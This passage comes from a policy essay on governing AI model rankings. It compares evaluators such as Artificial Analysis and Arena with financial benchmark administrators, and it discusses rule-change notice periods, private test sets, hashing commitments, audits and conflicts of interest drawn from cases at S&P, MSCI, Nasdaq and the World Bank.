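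IOSCO also allows small administrators to explain why they have not followed a recommendation. For example, a firm with too few staff to separate reporting lines can say so and describe what it does instead. Each administrator publishes a compliance statement every year. This approach would suit AI evaluators, some of which are much smaller than a stock exchange or a bank.

### The EU's retreat and the missing evidence

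The EU has since narrowed its rules because, according to *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025), they had put "a disproportionate regulatory burden" on administrators of smaller benchmarks. Since January 1, 2026, the main requirements have applied only to critical and significant benchmarks and two types of climate benchmark, with separate rules for some commodity benchmarks. A benchmark is significant if the financial products that refer to it are worth an average of at least €50 billion over six months. Authorities can also designate a smaller benchmark as significant if it has few substitutes and its failure would do serious harm. An administrator can ask to stay under the rules if its benchmark's average is at least €20 billion.

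FX News Group's *Danish regulator receives notification of CIBOR as significant benchmark* reports that Denmark's interbank rate, CIBOR, passed the €50 billion threshold and remains under supervision. AI rankings are outside this system because the regulation covers indices that financial products or investment funds refer to, and any bets tied to an AI ranking are presumably far too small to count.

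It is hard to tell whether regulation made benchmarks more accurate. Within a few years of the scandal, regulators fined banks, tightened governance and pressed administrators to rely on real transactions, so any improvement could have come from any of these changes. LIBOR's accuracy cannot be compared over a long period because the authorities replaced it, and the last panel of banks submitting dollar rates stopped in June 2023. The 2025 amendment explains the burden of the old rules but does not estimate their benefits.

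The new threshold may eventually provide better evidence. Researchers could count corrections, complaints and changes made without notice at benchmarks just above €50 billion and just below it, much as they compared companies near the cutoff between the Russell indices. Administrators below the threshold that choose to stay under the rules would complicate the comparison, because they are probably more careful. The amendment also let existing registrations continue for nine months, so the two groups did not fully separate until autumn 2026.

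### How AI evaluators compare

Artificial Analysis documents its method well. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights, the grading models, many of the exact prompts and the number of times each model attempts a test. It also describes how the company handles failed requests, retrying each up to 30 times and then reviewing any remaining failures by hand. Few financial administrators publish a method that an outsider could follow so closely.

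Its records of decisions are less detailed. The version history lists what changed in most versions, usually dated only by month, and seldom includes a reason. It does not show who approved a change or how far the change moved scores, although the company's announcements sometimes do. The four principles at the top of the methodology cover fair testing and transparency, but not who can object to a rule.

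Outside organisations also shape the index. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis adopted grading improvements from the team that created CritPt, the physics test, and regraded every model. Earlier in 2026 it had to replace two grading models because their developer was retiring them. If a developer recommends a temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, Artificial Analysis uses it. All of this may be sensible, but under the financial rules the evaluator would remain responsible for its suppliers' work and would have to disclose their roles and plan for losing one of them.

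Arena's changelog is the better record in that it gives exact dates and often the reported effect of a change. But it omits the switch to unique ranks and does not always give a reason for a change. Arena also requires written confirmation from developers who want a score before release, a counterpart to the code of conduct that financial administrators write for banks.

So far, the most effective way to object has been to criticise an evaluator in public. LMArena changed some of its practices after "The Leaderboard Illusion", but that paper had 13 authors, most of them at Cohere. A small laboratory that suspects an error in its score can't produce a study on that scale, so it would benefit most from a published complaints procedure.

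The members of an AI ranking's oversight committee would need to be chosen carefully. The EU rules allow a balanced committee that includes users and the parties that contribute data. If an AI evaluator copied this directly, the largest developers would probably take seats and could resist any test on which they did badly. Buyers and independent researchers should therefore hold the majority of seats, and developers could comment in writing.

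### Standards for third-party AI evaluators

Most new proposals for independent AI evaluation concern audits of developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify the safety and security claims of leading AI companies. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that former OpenAI employees founded to set standards for such audits. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* points out that independent auditors can currently usually access only a model's public interface.

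Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They also propose accreditation for auditors, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body to inspect the auditors, modeled on the American board that oversees accounting firms.

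The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly focuses on the access to their models that developers should give outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, describes how its members use outside assessments to confirm safety findings and bring in expertise they lack. None of this requires an evaluator to announce new ranking weights or answer a complaint about a rank.

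Guidance from governments is more general. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses third-party evaluators as a group, which could include companies that publish rankings. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. But best-practice advice is not binding, and an evaluator has little to lose by ignoring it.

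The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible, with enough detail for other evaluators to repeat the work where feasible. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in its summary of this advice that evaluators may withhold some material, partly to prevent "data contamination", in which test questions end up in a model's training data. This exception matters for rankings because tests with private questions or answers now make up most of the Intelligence Index.

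### The problem with private test sets

Private test sets limit gaming, but they also limit outside checks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) describes a further risk when a company both sells training data and ranks models. Even if the company acts honestly, the people who write its training examples may also mark its tests and may prefer answers that resemble their own.

Bansal and Maini simulated this with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two companies' human experts. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, and asked GPT-4o and Claude to compare the two copies' answers to 805 new queries.

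| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained on Claude | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% | GPT-4o's copy 7 points ahead |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% | Claude's copy 81 points ahead |

Changing the judge moved the gap by 88 points on an Elo-style scale, far more than separates most neighbours on a leaderboard. Bansal and Maini conclude that each judge favoured its own copy. The data show that the judges disagreed, but not how biased each one was. If the two copies were equally good, nearly all the bias was Claude's. If Claude's copy deserved to win 61% of the time, the bias was GPT-4o's. Telling these cases apart would require a neutral judge.

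The experiment included no human experts, so it is also weak evidence about them. It is more relevant to rankings that use language models as judges. A sceptic can have a different judge score the same answers if the test is public, but only the evaluator can do this if it is private.

Private questions may not stay private, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers means sending the questions there. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions, and that current methods protect the evaluator poorly. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so the developer never receives the questions. A private test could come to favour closed models if their developers kept and used the questions they received. Contracts can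 forbid this, but an evaluator would struggle to detect a breach.

### Checking a test without publishing it

An evaluator can let an independent auditor read the questions under a confidentiality agreement and re-mark a random sample. The sample can be fairly small. AutomationBench-AA has 657 private tasks and 5% of the index's weight. If an auditor re-marks one model's results on 100 of them and finds no mistakes, there is 95% confidence that fewer than 18 of the 657 results are wrong. Even if every mistake favoured that model, its index score would be too high by less than 0.14 points:

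5% × 18 / 657 = 0.14%

This works for tasks with a definite right answer. For AA-Briefcase, where judges compare the quality of office documents, the auditor would need to repeat the comparisons with other judges and report how often the verdict changed.

An evaluator can show that it has not altered the questions or answers by publishing a hash of each question with its answer before testing begins. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different code, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the code alone. The evaluator later reveals some of the questions and answers, and anyone can recalculate their hashes and compare them with the published ones. The evaluator should add a long random string to each item before hashing it, because a developer could otherwise check guesses about short questions and answers.

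Outsiders have to choose which tasks the evaluator reveals, for example by using a public lottery number to make a random draw. Suppose the evaluator had quietly altered 33 of the 657 tasks, about 5%. A random draw of 60 would include at least one altered task about 96% of the time. The evaluator would then have to replace those 60 tasks, since developers could train on them.

The same technique works for the rules. If Artificial Analysis had published a hash of its draft weights in August, it could have revealed the draft in September and shown that it came before Astra's release. It would also have to publish every hash in a numbered list and eventually reveal each draft, because otherwise an evaluator could hash ten different versions and later reveal only the one that suited it. Hashing doesn't show whether the questions are any good.

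Delayed release gives outsiders the most information. When the evaluator retires a private test, it publishes the questions, the models' answers and the marks. Anyone can then look for bad questions or have another judge mark the answers, even if the developers have withdrawn the models. But a mistake may have affected the ranking for a year before anyone finds it. Some questions, such as those about biological weapons, also have to stay private permanently.

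In the meantime, an evaluator can publish examples. Artificial Analysis provides AA-Briefcase-Lite, a small public dataset in the style of AA-Briefcase. Readers can use it to judge whether its tasks are realistic, but they can't tell whether the private tasks are equally sound.

### The case against heavy rules

Oversight takes up a larger share of a small evaluator's budget. Suppose a committee and an outside audit cost $150,000 a year. That is 15% of the budget for an evaluator that spends $1 million a year, but 0.3% for one that spends $50 million. IOSCO warns that its principles could become a barrier to new benchmarks if regulators applied them without regard to size. Arena began as a university research project and might never have opened if it had first needed an oversight committee and an auditor.

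Fewer evaluators would also mean fewer independent checks. Epoch AI's separate index gave a similar order to version 4.3, which was one reason to think that version 4.3 ranked Astra more accurately. Rules that leave only two or three approved evaluators would make each ranking tidier and harder to challenge. Developers may also trust an approved ranking too much and put more effort into its tests.

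A ranking combines facts, such as a model passing 59% of the tasks in a test, with opinions, such as coding deserving 25% of an index. American courts have protected such opinions. The software company ZL Technologies sued Gartner over its low position in a "Magic Quadrant" chart and lost because the courts treated the position as opinion. A law that prescribed tests or weights could well face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Requirements to disclose conflicts or keep accurate records would be easier to defend. IOSCO's financial rules similarly leave administrators free to choose their own methods.

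These are good reasons not to copy the EU's original law, but they do not justify having no procedure. Even an evaluator with five staff can name the person who approves rule changes, log the reason for each change, keep dated drafts for five years and have someone who did not make the decision answer complaints. It can also explain once a year which of IOSCO's other recommendations it does not follow. An outside audit is easier to justify once the evaluator earns substantial income from the developers it ranks, or relies on private tests that nobody else has examined.

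## Deciding how much notice to give

The notice period is the time between announcing a rule change and applying it. An evaluator that logs every decision and keeps dated drafts can still surprise everyone if it gives no notice. Artificial Analysis gave none for version 4.2 of its index, released the day after GPT-6 Astra's launch, and called the change "an immediate interim update". Financial index providers usually give a month or more of notice for an important change, and they have long experience with the drawbacks of doing so.

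### How an index provider changes a rule

FTSE Russell (2025), the index business of the London Stock Exchange Group, describes how it changes the rules of its indexes. A proposal may come from an index's yearly review, an advisory committee, a client or a change in the law. The company's Index Governance Board decides whether to consult the public. If it does, FTSE Russell publishes a document that explains what may change and why, and usually takes comments for at least four weeks. The board then decides, and FTSE Russell announces the decision with a summary of the comments. Users get at least one month's notice of any material change. The board can also give existing index members up to five years to meet a new requirement.

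How much notice a provider gives depends a lot on whether it considers a change "material". FTSE Russell counts changes to eligibility, construction and the timing of reviews as material. For other changes, it publishes the new text and a starting date, with no minimum notice. In December 2024, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2024) reworded its rule for measuring how heavily investors trade a company's shares, called this a "clarification" and applied it the same day. That label may have been accurate, but the provider decides which label to use. FTSE Russell (2024) has a more objective criterion for its most important exchange-rate benchmarks. It considers, among other things, whether the change would significantly alter the published value after the usual rounding.

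A provider that consults people does not have to do what they ask. In June 2026, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) finished a consultation on very large companies and left the S&P 500's entry rules unchanged, noting that its committee "is not bound by any comments".

### Notice of a rule and notice of a listing

A provider that adds or removes one company under existing rules can give much less notice than one that changes the rules. Users already know how the index works, and the funds only have to arrange their trades.

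S&P's notice periods for single changes depend on the event. After a merger, S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Equity Indices Policies & Practices Methodology* (2026) generally requires one business day's notice for most American shares and two for others. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) gives five business days' notice when a large new company qualifies for fast-track entry to its broad-market indices. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Global 1200 Capped Sector Indices and S&P Global 100 Capped Index* (2026) lengthened the notice for the quarterly rebalancing of some global indices from one week to two. MSCI (2026) gave 19 days' notice in August 2026, when it added 55 securities to its main world index and deleted 92.

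Stock index providers allow more time for rule changes. On May 27, 2026, S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P U.S. Indices Eligible Exchanges Methodology Update* (2026) announced a change that would apply 40 days later, when a new exchange, TXSE, opened on July 6. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) and MSCI took comments for 15 weeks on possible changes to the system that sorts companies into industries.

| Provider | Time for comments | Notice of a rule change | Notice of an addition or deletion |
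|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 15 weeks (industry classification, 2026) | 40 days (new exchange, 2026); none ("clarification", 2024) | 1–2 business days (mergers); 5 business days (fast-track entry); 2 weeks (some global indices) |
| MSCI | About 2 months (digital-asset companies, 2025) | 46 days (non-operating companies, 2026) | 19 days (August 2026 review) |
| FTSE Russell | Usually at least 4 weeks | At least 1 month if material | Depends on the index |
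| Nasdaq | 25 days (Nasdaq-100, 2026) | 32 days (Nasdaq-100, 2026) | 5 trading days (fast entry) |

A written minimum notice period does not settle every case. On March 26, 2026, FTSE Russell decided to lower a requirement for some foreign companies in its British indices but delayed the change until the June review, according to its *FTSE UK Index Series* (2026). But its new entry rules for large listings in the Russell indices were "effective immediately", according to Crowdfund Insider's *London Stock Exchange Group Index Provider FTSE Russell Announces Updates* (2026). Because those rules changed eligibility, a reader of the policy would have expected a month's notice. FTSE Russell's *IPO Fast Entry Consultation* (2026), which asked for responses by March 18, had at least warned people that a change was coming.

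### MSCI and the companies that hold Bitcoin

In October 2025 MSCI proposed to exclude from its indexes companies whose main business is holding Bitcoin or other digital assets, if those holdings made up at least half of their total assets. Some investors had told MSCI that such companies resembled investment funds, which MSCI does not include in its indexes. MSCI's *Consultation on Digital Asset Treasury Companies* (2025) listed 39 securities that the rule might affect, 19 of them already in an MSCI index. One company, Strategy, accounted for about 80% of the value of those 19, counting only freely traded shares. Bloomberg's *MSCI Shelves Crypto-Exclusion Plan But Signals Wider Review* (2026) put the value of Strategy's Bitcoin at more than $60 billion.

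Strategy and its shareholders stood to lose from the proposal because funds that track MSCI's indexes would have had to sell the company's shares, while traders who had bet against the shares stood to gain. MSCI also had an interest, since it earns fees based on the assets in those funds.

MSCI dropped the proposal on January 6, 2026, and promised a broader consultation. Reuters (2026) reported that Strategy's shares rose about 6% in after-hours trading. The rise roughly indicates how much investors valued index membership, although it isn't adjusted for Bitcoin's price movement that evening.

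The companies did not get everything they wanted. MSCI stopped counting any new shares they issued and postponed new additions, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSTR Avoids MSCI Exclusion But Critics Warn That Risks Remain*. The consultation document had proposed only exclusion, so nobody could comment on this freeze beforehand.

| | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for exclusion | Digital assets are at least 50% of total assets | Few operating assets, plus four of five warning signs |
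| Comments due | December 31, 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Decision | January 6, 2026: dropped | October 15, 2026: adopted with minor changes |
| Effective date | Planned for the February 2026 review | Close of November 30, 2026 |

The second proposal does not mention digital assets in its criteria. Under MSCI's *Consultation on Eligibility of Non-Operating Companies* (2026), a company is safe if more than half its assets are operating assets, the kind it uses to run a business. Otherwise MSCI checks five warning signs:

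- operating assets are below 20% of total assets
- operating expenses are below 5% of total assets
- the business uses up more cash than it brings in
- changes in the value of its holdings are large compared with both its assets and its sales
- it relies heavily on outside money to buy more assets

Four signs make a company ineligible. MSCI treats existing members more leniently. Their first threshold is 10% instead of 20%, and MSCI removes them only if they fail on two annual filings in a row. After one failure, MSCI puts the company on a public watchlist, which gives it about a year's notice before it can be removed.

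MSCI tried the proposed test on its broad world index and found that it would delete three companies: Strategy; Metaplanet, a Japanese holder of Bitcoin; and Yellow Cake, a British holder of uranium. The Bitcoin miners MARA and Riot had been on the 2025 list but were neither among the deletions nor on the watchlist.

EconoTimes' *MSCI Adopts New Screen for Non-Operating Companies in Indexes* (2026) reported that MSCI adopted the new test on October 15 and set November 11 for the final list of affected companies. EconoTimes' *Strategy Set for MSCI Index Removal as Filing Shows 851,305 Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) confirmed that Strategy would leave two indexes on November 30.

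Consultation therefore improved the rule, although MSCI still eventually judged Strategy ineligible. A rule that treats uranium and Bitcoin alike is easier to defend than one written for a single kind of asset. But consultation also caused a nine-month delay, during which index funds had to keep the company. Between September 2025 and May 2026, the value of Strategy's freely traded shares fell from $84.1 billion to $23.9 billion by MSCI's figures. Nobody could have known in January that waiting would go badly for the funds' customers, but a long consultation exposes them to that risk.

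Outsiders also can't tell whose arguments changed MSCI's mind, because MSCI keeps comments confidential unless the commenters ask for publication.

### Nasdaq and the very large newcomers

The Nasdaq-100 contains the 100 largest non-financial companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. Until 2026, a new company usually had to wait for the yearly review or for another company to leave before it could join. In February, Nasdaq (2026) proposed admitting a newcomer after 15 trading days if it ranked among the 40 largest members, which then meant a value of at least about $100 billion. The law firm Ashurst (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX as the large listings investors were waiting for.

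Such companies and their early shareholders would benefit if index funds bought their shares within weeks. Nasdaq would also benefit, because it runs the exchange as well as the index, and faster entry gives a large company another reason to list there. Investors in the funds would own the new stock sooner, at a price based on little trading.

According to Nasdaq's summary of responses (2026), fund managers mostly supported the idea. Several individual investors opposed it in nearly identical letters, warning that money would flow automatically into unproven or overvalued companies. The similar wording suggests an organised campaign, but it does not weaken their argument. Nasdaq did not report how many responses were for or against. It kept the 15 days and allowed itself to extend them when an entry would conflict with a scheduled rebalancing.

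The consultation had more effect on a second proposal, about companies that sell only a small part of their shares to the public. The old rules excluded a company if less than 10% of its listed shares were freely traded, and otherwise counted all its listed shares. Nasdaq proposed to remove the minimum and count a percentage of each company's listed shares equal to five times the percentage that was freely traded, up to 100%. After the consultation, it cut the multiple to three.

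In Nasdaq's example, a company has $500 billion of listed shares, of which 5%, or $25 billion, trade freely. Under the first proposal, the company's weight in the index would be based on five times that amount, or $125 billion. Under the final rule, it is based on three times, or $75 billion. If index funds own 2% of the value of everything in the index, they need $2.5 billion of the company's shares under the first proposal and $1.5 billion under the final rule, which is 10% and 6% of the freely traded shares.

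Nasdaq told its critics that the adjustment was more conservative than the existing rule. This is true for companies with 10% or more of their shares trading freely, but the new rule is looser for a company with 5%, which could not have joined before.

Nasdaq (2026) took comments from February 2 to 27, announced its decision on March 30 and applied the new rules from May 1. It expected most changes to the index's contents to wait until June 22. A newly listed company can enter much faster. Nasdaq's *Index Methodology* (2026) ranks it at the end of its seventh trading day, and Nasdaq's *Index Methodology Change Log* (2026) sets the announcement for the tenth day and entry for the fifteenth. S&P considered the same kind of company in the same months and refused to change the S&P 500, so the provider's policy seems to matter more than whether it consulted.

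### What notice costs index funds

Once an index provider announces that it will add a share, other traders can buy the share and sell it to the index funds on the effective date. Suppose the share costs $100 at the announcement, $104 on the effective date and $101 a month later. A fund that bought at $104 has lost $3 a share by then. The index also added the share at $104, so the fund's return still matches the index's, and its customers are unlikely to notice the loss.

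Antti Petajisto estimated this cost in *The Index Premium and Its Hidden Cost for Index Funds* (2011), using changes from 1990 to 2005.

| Index | Average price effect, additions | Average price effect, deletions | Minimum yearly cost | Cost on $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +8.8% | −15.1% | 0.21–0.28% | $21–28 |
| Russell 2000 | +4.7% | −4.6% | 0.38–0.77% | $38–77 |

The Russell 2000 was more expensive to track although its price effects were smaller, because it replaces many more of its members each year.

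These figures are probably too high for the S&P 500 today, since the price effect of joining it has largely disappeared. They also measure the whole cost of forced buying, and only part of that comes from notice. Without notice, the funds would have to find sellers within hours, and the price might jump just as far. Notice lets specialist traders gather the shares in advance, and competition between them limits what they earn. S&P's decision in August 2026 to double its notice for some indices suggests it values time to prepare more than secrecy.

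### What developers can do with notice

With a month's notice, an AI developer can retrain its model, while a listed company can do little to change whether it belongs in an index. Notice in AI rankings is therefore more likely to change the scores than to cause trading losses, and the effect depends on what the evaluator reveals.

Telling developers what a test will contain is the most dangerous kind of notice, because they can then train on the questions or on close copies. Under version 5 of the Intelligence Index, a 10-point gain on a test with 15% of the weight raises a model's overall score by 1.5 points, more than the one-point gap between the top two models. A 10-point gain is plausible, since Cohere's researchers more than doubled a small model's win rate on one test by training it on similar data.

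But keeping the plan to add a public test secret protects only the first set of results, for models that are already out. Once the evaluator adds the test to its index, developers can train every later model to do well on it.

Announcing weights in advance lets developers redirect their effort. If an evaluator announces that office work will count for 15% of the index instead of 5%, each extra point on that test will add 0.15 points to the index instead of 0.05. Developers may then spend more on office work and less on something else. Customers benefit if the test is a fair sample of office work, and that benefit is arguably what a ranking is for. They lose out if developers can raise their scores with a trick that does not help on real documents.

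Giving no notice prevents both kinds of preparation but lets the evaluator choose when to change the rules. Suppose an evaluator has new rules ready and wants a certain developer to come first. Launches change the list every week, and the new rules would put that developer on top in one week out of four. If the date is fixed in advance, the chance is 25%. If the evaluator can pick any of four weeks, the chance that the developer would come first in at least one of them is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. This exaggerates the advantage because it treats the weeks as independent, when most models stay on the list from one week to the next. An honest evaluator has the same freedom and cannot prove that it did not use it to favor a developer.

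Evaluators should tell everyone about a change at the same time, however much notice they give. They often test models for developers before release, and a passing remark to one developer about a coming test would give it a head start while the others had no warning.

### Remedies

Fixed revision dates keep the evaluator from choosing when to change the rules. The index providers mostly work this way, and the fund managers who answered Nasdaq's consultation welcomed its plan to move occasional adjustments into the quarterly schedule. Quarterly dates would have combined the nine versions that Artificial Analysis issued in 2026 into about four. The evaluator could still change the content at the last minute, so it also has to freeze the rules some weeks before each date. Developers could use those weeks to hurry out a model that does well under the old rules, but its advantage would last only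 until the revision. The evaluator can also publish a watchlist of tests, as MSCI does for companies. For instance, it could promise to replace any test on which the best model exceeds 90% at two revisions in a row, so that nobody could suspect it of retiring the test to hurt a particular model.

An evaluator can announce a rule change by publishing the weights, the kind of task, the marking method and a few examples, while keeping the test itself secret. Artificial Analysis did a little of this on September 4, when it raised private tests to 40% of the index, double the share in version 4.1, and said the share would rise again in version 5, which followed 53 days later. Developers learned the direction of the change but could not train on the answers. Announcing the rule but withholding the questions is the best of the remedies for private tests. For public tests, the evaluator can announce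 early that it will replace a coding test worth 15%, and name the replacement shortly before the change. Outsiders cannot criticise a test they have not seen, so an independent auditor should read it first.

A ban on changes close to major launches sounds sensible and works badly when launches are frequent. If four major models come out in a typical month at random times, the chance that a given day has no launch within a week on either side is

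e^(−15 × 4/30) = e^(−2) ≈ 14%

With three days on either side, the chance is 39%. An evaluator that followed the stricter rule could make almost no changes, and any developer could delay a revision by launching a model. A better safeguard is to publish every new model's scores under both the old and new rules for a few weeks around a revision.

Some faults, such as leaked answers or a broken marking program, need to be fixed immediately. FTSE Russell allows immediate changes in exceptional circumstances, with as much notice as practicable, and requires an internal review afterwards for its critical benchmarks. An AI evaluator should write down in advance what counts as an emergency. A surprising score should not count, because the exception would then cover the decisions that fixed dates are meant to control. The fast pace of the field, which Artificial Analysis gave as its reason for version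 4.2, should not count either, because it applies every month. For each emergency change, the evaluator should publish the reason, the effect on scores and the approver's name. The change should lapse at the next revision unless it passes the normal procedure.

Notice rules need a definition of a material change that does not depend on how the evaluator describes it. Evaluators could easily adapt FTSE Russell's rounding criterion and treat a change as material if it alters the rounded score or rank of any of the top ten models. Under this definition, the August 2026 change of graders would probably have needed notice, although Artificial Analysis numbered it as a small patch.

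### A sample calendar

Suppose about four major models come out each month and the evaluator revises its index every 13 weeks. For a revision on March 2, 2027, the schedule could look like this.

| Date | Weeks before the change | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 12 | 7 | Publish the proposed weights, kinds of test and marking methods, with examples; invite comments |
| February 2 | 4 | Close comments |
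| February 9 | 3 | Publish the decision, the comments and replies; freeze the rules |
| February 23 | 1 | Name any new public tests; publish a preview of the ranking under the new rules |
| March 2 | 0 | Switch the main ranking to the new rules |
| March 30 | 4 after | Stop scoring new models under the old rules |
| April 13 | 6 after | Publish the proposal for June 1 |

The evaluator should publish developers' comments under their names. MSCI has reasons to protect its respondents, but an AI ranking has only a handful of leading developers, each with an obvious interest in the outcome. Readers need to know which of them asked for a test to be removed.

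Suppose a developer launches a model on February 26 and it scores no better than the one it replaces, as Astra did. The evaluator publishes the model's score under both sets of rules that day. If the new rules put it four points higher, nobody can say that the evaluator wrote them in response to the launch, because it froze them on February 9. If the score looks wrong under both sets, the evaluator can say so in a note and propose a fix in April. If the answers to a private test leak on March 10, the evaluator can drop that test the same day, spread its weight proportionally over the others and publish the reason.

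Scoring new models twice for four weeks would cost about $12,000 per revision, if each extra run costs roughly the $3,000 that Artificial Analysis spent on Astra. Delay is the larger drawback. A fault found just before a proposal is due takes seven weeks to fix, and one found just afterwards takes 20, for an average of 13 or 14 weeks. In that time, the evaluator would add a dozen newer models to a main ranking it knew was faulty. An evaluator that finds this too slow could revise every two months or shorten the comment period to two weeks, while keeping the freeze before the change.

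A voting leaderboard can use the same calendar for changes to its formula or display, since it has no questions to leak. Filters against fake votes are an exception. If Arena announced three weeks ahead how it would recognise suspicious voters, people casting fake votes would have time to change their behaviour. Arena can instead announce that a new filter is coming, apply it without explaining how it works, and then report how many votes it removed and which models changed rank.

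## Keeping payment away from ranking decisions

Fixed revision dates limit an evaluator's opportunities to favour a developer, but they do not remove its motives for doing so. Arena and Artificial Analysis both earn money from companies whose models they rank. Outsiders can hardly tell whether this money changes a ranking, because they rarely know who the customers are or what they pay. Better evidence comes from finance and from a World Bank ranking of countries, where researchers and investigators could find out who had paid or complained and compare that with the results.

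### Credit-rating customers and the S&P 500

Companies that want to borrow pay S&P Global for credit ratings, which are opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. S&P also runs the S&P 500, and a committee of its employees decides which companies join. Moody's, its main competitor in ratings, has no stock index, so buying a Moody's rating can't help a company get into one.

*Is Stock Index Membership for Sale?* (Li, Liu and Wei, 2021) used this difference to study 773 additions between 1980 and 2018. A company outside the index had on average a 0.16% chance of joining in any quarter. Companies that had bought a new S&P rating within about a year had a chance 0.16 percentage points higher than companies that had bought only from Moody's, after adjusting for S&P's published entry criteria, such as size, profits and trading volume. That increase roughly doubles the average chance.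 The effect was strongest for companies ranked 301st to 500th by market value, which are near the borderline for entry.

Companies also behaved as if they expected buying S&P's ratings to help them join the index. When two members of the index announced a merger, which would free a place, large companies outside the index increased their purchases of S&P ratings by 0.9 percentage points more than small ones did, compared with 0.4 points for Moody's ratings. After S&P made foreign companies ineligible for the index in July 2002, foreign companies listed in the United States cut their purchases of S&P ratings by 46% relative to American ones, while their purchases from Moody's did not change significantly. This is good evidence of what companies believed, but S&P's committee may never have favored companies that bought ratings.

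S&P called the paper flawed. It said its ratings and index businesses were separate and that it kept analytical work apart from commercial work, according to BloombergQuint's *S&P 500 Membership May Be ‘For Sale,’ NBER Research Suggests*. David Blitzer, who led the index committee for much of the period, said he could not speak to anyone in the ratings business without a lawyer present and would not have known which companies were that business's customers, according to Axios' *S&P denies allegations it sells index inclusion* (2021). But S&P publishes most of its ratings, so a committee member could have looked them up without speaking to anyone.

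The comparison with Moody's largely rules out the innocent explanation that a growing company needs a rating because it borrows to expand, and later joins the index because it has grown. Such a company could use either agency.

Li and colleagues are less convincing when they conclude that 97% of additions involved discretion. They base this on a statistical model in which the published criteria explained only about 3% of the variation in which companies joined. The share could be almost that low even if the committee never broke a rule. Suppose 130 of 3,000 companies outside the index meet every criterion, and the committee draws six of them by lottery each quarter. The criteria would explain only about 4% of the variation, because they can't predict which eligible companies will be drawn. There is better evidence that S&P departed from its rules: about a third of the additions in 2015–2018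 appeared to violate at least one of them, although the researchers had to approximate some of S&P's measures.

A journal published a revised version in March 2026 as *Credit Rating Purchases and S&P 500 Index Membership Decisions* (Li, Liu and Wei, 2026). Wei summarised it in Free Malaysia Today's *Can companies buy their way into the S&P 500?* (2026), giving recent buyers of S&P ratings a 21.4% chance of joining, compared with 15.5% for companies outside the index in general. These figures are not comparable with the 0.16% in the first version, which has a different base. The first version also found that companies admitted by discretion later performed worse than those the rules would have chosen. Wei now claims only that they did no better.

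The link between buying ratings and joining the index is therefore credible, but nobody has shown how a purchase would have reached the committee.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Until July 1974, investors paid for S&P's ratings of corporate bonds. S&P then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, four years after Moody's did. Because both agencies rated many of the same bonds, researchers can compare S&P's ratings before and after the change with those of Moody's, whose payment arrangements stayed the same.

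*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) studied bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, because the fee was probably higher or the issuer had more reason to want a better rating.

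Better ratings saved issuers about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. That implies an average bond issue of about $51 million.

The higher ratings may also have been more accurate, because an issuer that pays an agency may show it private information. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting default. Their more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher issuer profits later. Both explanations can be partly right, because private information would help most with risky borrowers, who also have the most to gain from a generous rating.

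AI evaluators face the same trade-off. A developer that pays for a test before launch also gives the evaluator early access and technical help, which can prevent mistakes such as running the model with the wrong settings. Developers that don't pay may therefore get lower scores even if the evaluator is honest.

### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In October 2017 its staff finished a new edition in which China fell from 78th place to 85th. The Bank was then asking its member governments for more capital, and senior Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about the ranking, though China did not pay for its place.

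The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), describes three attempts to raise China's rank. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had staff recalculate the rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff then considered using the better-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai instead of averaging the two, but this would have raised other countries as well. Finally, a small group looked for questionable data points that they could change with little effect on other countries. They changed three, which raised China's score by nearly a point and returned the country to 78th.

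Both changes to the general rules ran into obstacles, but small judgements about one country's data did not. An AI evaluator's outside auditor should therefore check how staff handled individual results, such as failed runs and disputed answers, as closely as it checks the ranking's weights.

Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in a statement that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (IMF, 2021). Kurtenbach (2021) reports in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* that the fund's board said its own review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly.

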